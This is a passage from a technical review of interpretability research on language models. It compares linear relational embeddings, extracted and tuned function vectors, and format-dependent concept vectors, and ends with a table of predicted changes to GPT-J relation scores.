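where $H$ is entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first entropy is that of the average probabilities, and the second is the average entropy of the individual answers. If the model's probabilities never change, the two are equal and $C = 1$. If the model is always certain and uses all answers equally often, $C = 0$. Gemma scored 0.91 on subjectivity. The same check would be useful for relations such as person to university, where the model may keep predicting the same first token.

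The score also depends on the layer and the wording of the question. A probe could recover language and tense from early layers, while truthfulness and subjectivity were clearest in the middle layers. Writing the question about a sentence's language in Italian instead of English lowered agreement from 0.98 to 0.90 in Llama and from 0.62 to 0.51 in Gemma.

This kind of probe cannot retest the relations with the least faithful LREs. It learns separate weights for each answer, so it cannot output answers that were missing from its training data, as most fathers' names would be. An LRE can output such answers because it uses the model's decoder, which covers the whole vocabulary.

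### A perfect score that may be automatic

In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) tested 40 relations in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and in RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two models that encode text but do not generate it. For each relation, they joined the vectors of two words into one long vector and looked for a matrix $M$ that sends every related pair to zero and every unrelated pair to a vector of length at least 1. The error was zero for all 20 word-form relations, which at first seems to be strong evidence about word forms. The error averaged about 0.46 for encyclopedic relations such as country to language, and 0.81 to 0.92 for relations between meanings such as part to whole.

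The zero may be weak evidence about the models. Two joined GloVe vectors have 600 numbers, but the relations that form new words, such as "able" to "unable", have only 101 to 202 related pairs each. With so few pairs, hundreds of directions remain in which every related pair has a length of zero, whatever the words mean. $M$ can use those directions, so random vectors would probably score just as well. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also calculate the error on the same pairs that they use to fit the matrix, so we can't tell from the score whether $M$ would work for new words.

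The higher errors partly follow from how the words are paired. Suppose the related pairs include India with Hindi, India with English, and the United Kingdom with English. Then

$$(\text{UK}, \text{English}) - (\text{India}, \text{English}) + (\text{India}, \text{Hindi}) = (\text{UK}, \text{Hindi})$$

If $M$ sends the three pairs on the left to zero, it must also send the unrelated pair on the right to zero. No set of word vectors could then give zero error for this relation. The study therefore gives little reason to revise any LRE score. Testing $M$ on new words would make the study more informative.

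### Tuning a function vector

There is stronger evidence that existing methods underestimate function vectors. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* extracts a vector in the usual way, then adjusts its numbers by gradient descent so that adding it makes the right answer more likely, without changing the language model. The paper tunes the vectors on 10 to 987 word pairs, depending on the relation, and tests them on other pairs.

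| Model | No vector | Extracted vector | Tuned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.4% | 16.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-J | 5.1% | 54.1% | 87.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.3% | 68.5% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% | 65.9% | 90.0% |

These are average zero-shot accuracies on simple tasks such as capitals and antonyms. The GPT-J average of 87.2% appears to cover the six tasks for which Todd and colleagues published scores. If so, accuracy on past tense must have been at least $6 \times 87.2 - 5 \times 100 = 23.2\%$, or 48% if the other five tasks averaged 95%. A simpler correction, subtracting an average activation from each vector, helped much less. With vectors added at layer 15, it raised the six-task average from 42.3% to 45.7%, while tuning raised it to 75.2%.

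Tuning also helped on 79 more abstract relations, such as cause and effect. In GPT-J, the right answer was among the top five tokens 30.2% of the time with the original vectors and 60.8% with the tuned ones. Part of this gain arose because the researchers extracted one vector for each broad type of relation, so tuning was the first step that used only examples of the specific relation. The test sets had only about three to five pairs per relation.

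Extraction tests whether the vector that GPT-J forms from examples is enough to trigger the task, while tuning tests whether any vector would be enough. Even randomly initialized vectors became useful after tuning, although they usually did worse than those initialized from an extracted vector. A high score after tuning therefore shows that a single vector can trigger the task, but not that the model normally uses such a vector.

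For the same reason, comparing tuned function vectors with Jacobian LREs would be unfair. Tuning uses correct answers, so the fair comparison is with an affine map trained on correct answers, like the probes described above. A study could compare extracted vectors with Jacobian LREs and, separately, tuned vectors with trained maps. The second comparison might be harder to interpret, because when most tasks score near 90%, small errors can change their ranking.

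### Vectors that depend on the prompt's format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors contain a good deal of information about a prompt's format. They extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and past tense, from English questions, questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 even though the set included all seven relations, so cosine similarity depended more on format than on relation.

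Antonym vectors taken from different kinds of prompts have different effects. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation, and the query was "salty". A vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts instead favored the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

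Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads that represent the relation itself. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of 1,050 prompts, and checked whether prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs regardless of format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In the "salty" example, the antonym concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format it came from. In each of the four models, the five best heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the five best for function vectors.

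Concept vectors had almost no effect in the zero-shot test, even though they represent the relation more consistently than function vectors do. They seem to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests, but not to start one. Low zero-shot accuracy therefore does not mean the model lacks a compact representation of the relation. The representation may be in attention heads that the standard method ignores because those heads do not cause the model to perform the task.

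Prompt format probably does not explain the low scores in GPT-J, because Todd and colleagues' main test used the same question-and-answer layout as the extraction prompts. But format complicates the comparison with LREs, whose prompts usually state the relation in words. Function vectors extracted from LRE-style prompts could give a different ranking of tasks.

### A vector that does the wrong task

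High scores can also mislead. A small, unreviewed experiment posted on a forum in 2026 extracted function vectors from Llama 3.2 3B for tasks such as "give the month three months later". When the examples used only four different months, the model still learned the task from the prompt. The vector was almost identical when extracted from different prompts, and adding it raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. But when the vectors came from examples using September to December, 95% of the answers were a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift.

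This error was not visible in the average because the average covered all 12 possible shifts. A vector that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 months would score 25%. Vectors extracted from all 12 months did better, so the problem seems to come from examples that are too similar. Only one model and one family of tasks were tested, but the same mistake could affect other relations.

Capitals are an obvious case to check, because a vector for "largest city" would also score well on a list of capitals. Testing on the 22 countries that Rohweder and colleagues used, whose capital is not their largest city, would show whether this happens. Todd and colleagues' result for South Africa is mildly reassuring, since Pretoria is not the country's largest city.

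### Which scores are most likely to change

The table gives the changes that seem most likely if researchers repeat the GPT-J comparison with better methods. These are judgments, not measurements.

| Score | Current value | Likely change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, function vector | 19.7% | Large rise | Tuned vectors do much better on average, and task vectors already reach 76% |
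| Athlete to sport, function vector | Little effect | Rise | The standard heads may not suit this task |
| Product to company, LRE | 0.31 | Some rise | The score varies widely between sets of examples, and OLMo-3-7B reaches 0.68 |
| Landmark to country, LRE | 0.36 | Some rise | OLMo-3-7B reaches 0.80 |
| Country to capital, LRE | 0.88 | Some fall | The test covers only 24 familiar countries |
| Country to capital, function vector | 83.2% | Little change | It already covers 197 countries, though the vector may partly encode the largest city |
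| Father, mother and chief executive, LRE | 0.06 to 0.14 | Little change | Other layers and examples did not help for chief executives, and OLMo-3-7B scores equally low on all three |

The prediction for past tense is the safest, because evidence from task vectors, natural sentences and tuning all supports it. The prediction for sport is less certain. The sport vector already decodes to the names of sports, so the missing part may be the step that connects a particular athlete to one of them. Tuning could supply that step, but it could also just favor the most common sport, and a test would have to rule this out.

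Most of these changes would move relations from the "LRE alone" and "FV alone" cells to "both succeed". The two methods would then seem to agree more often, but the rank correlation might not rise if the scores cluster near the top.

The chief-executive relation, which still has no function vector score, would be the best relation to test with a tuned vector. If even a tuned vector failed, it would be much harder to attribute the failure to the extraction method.
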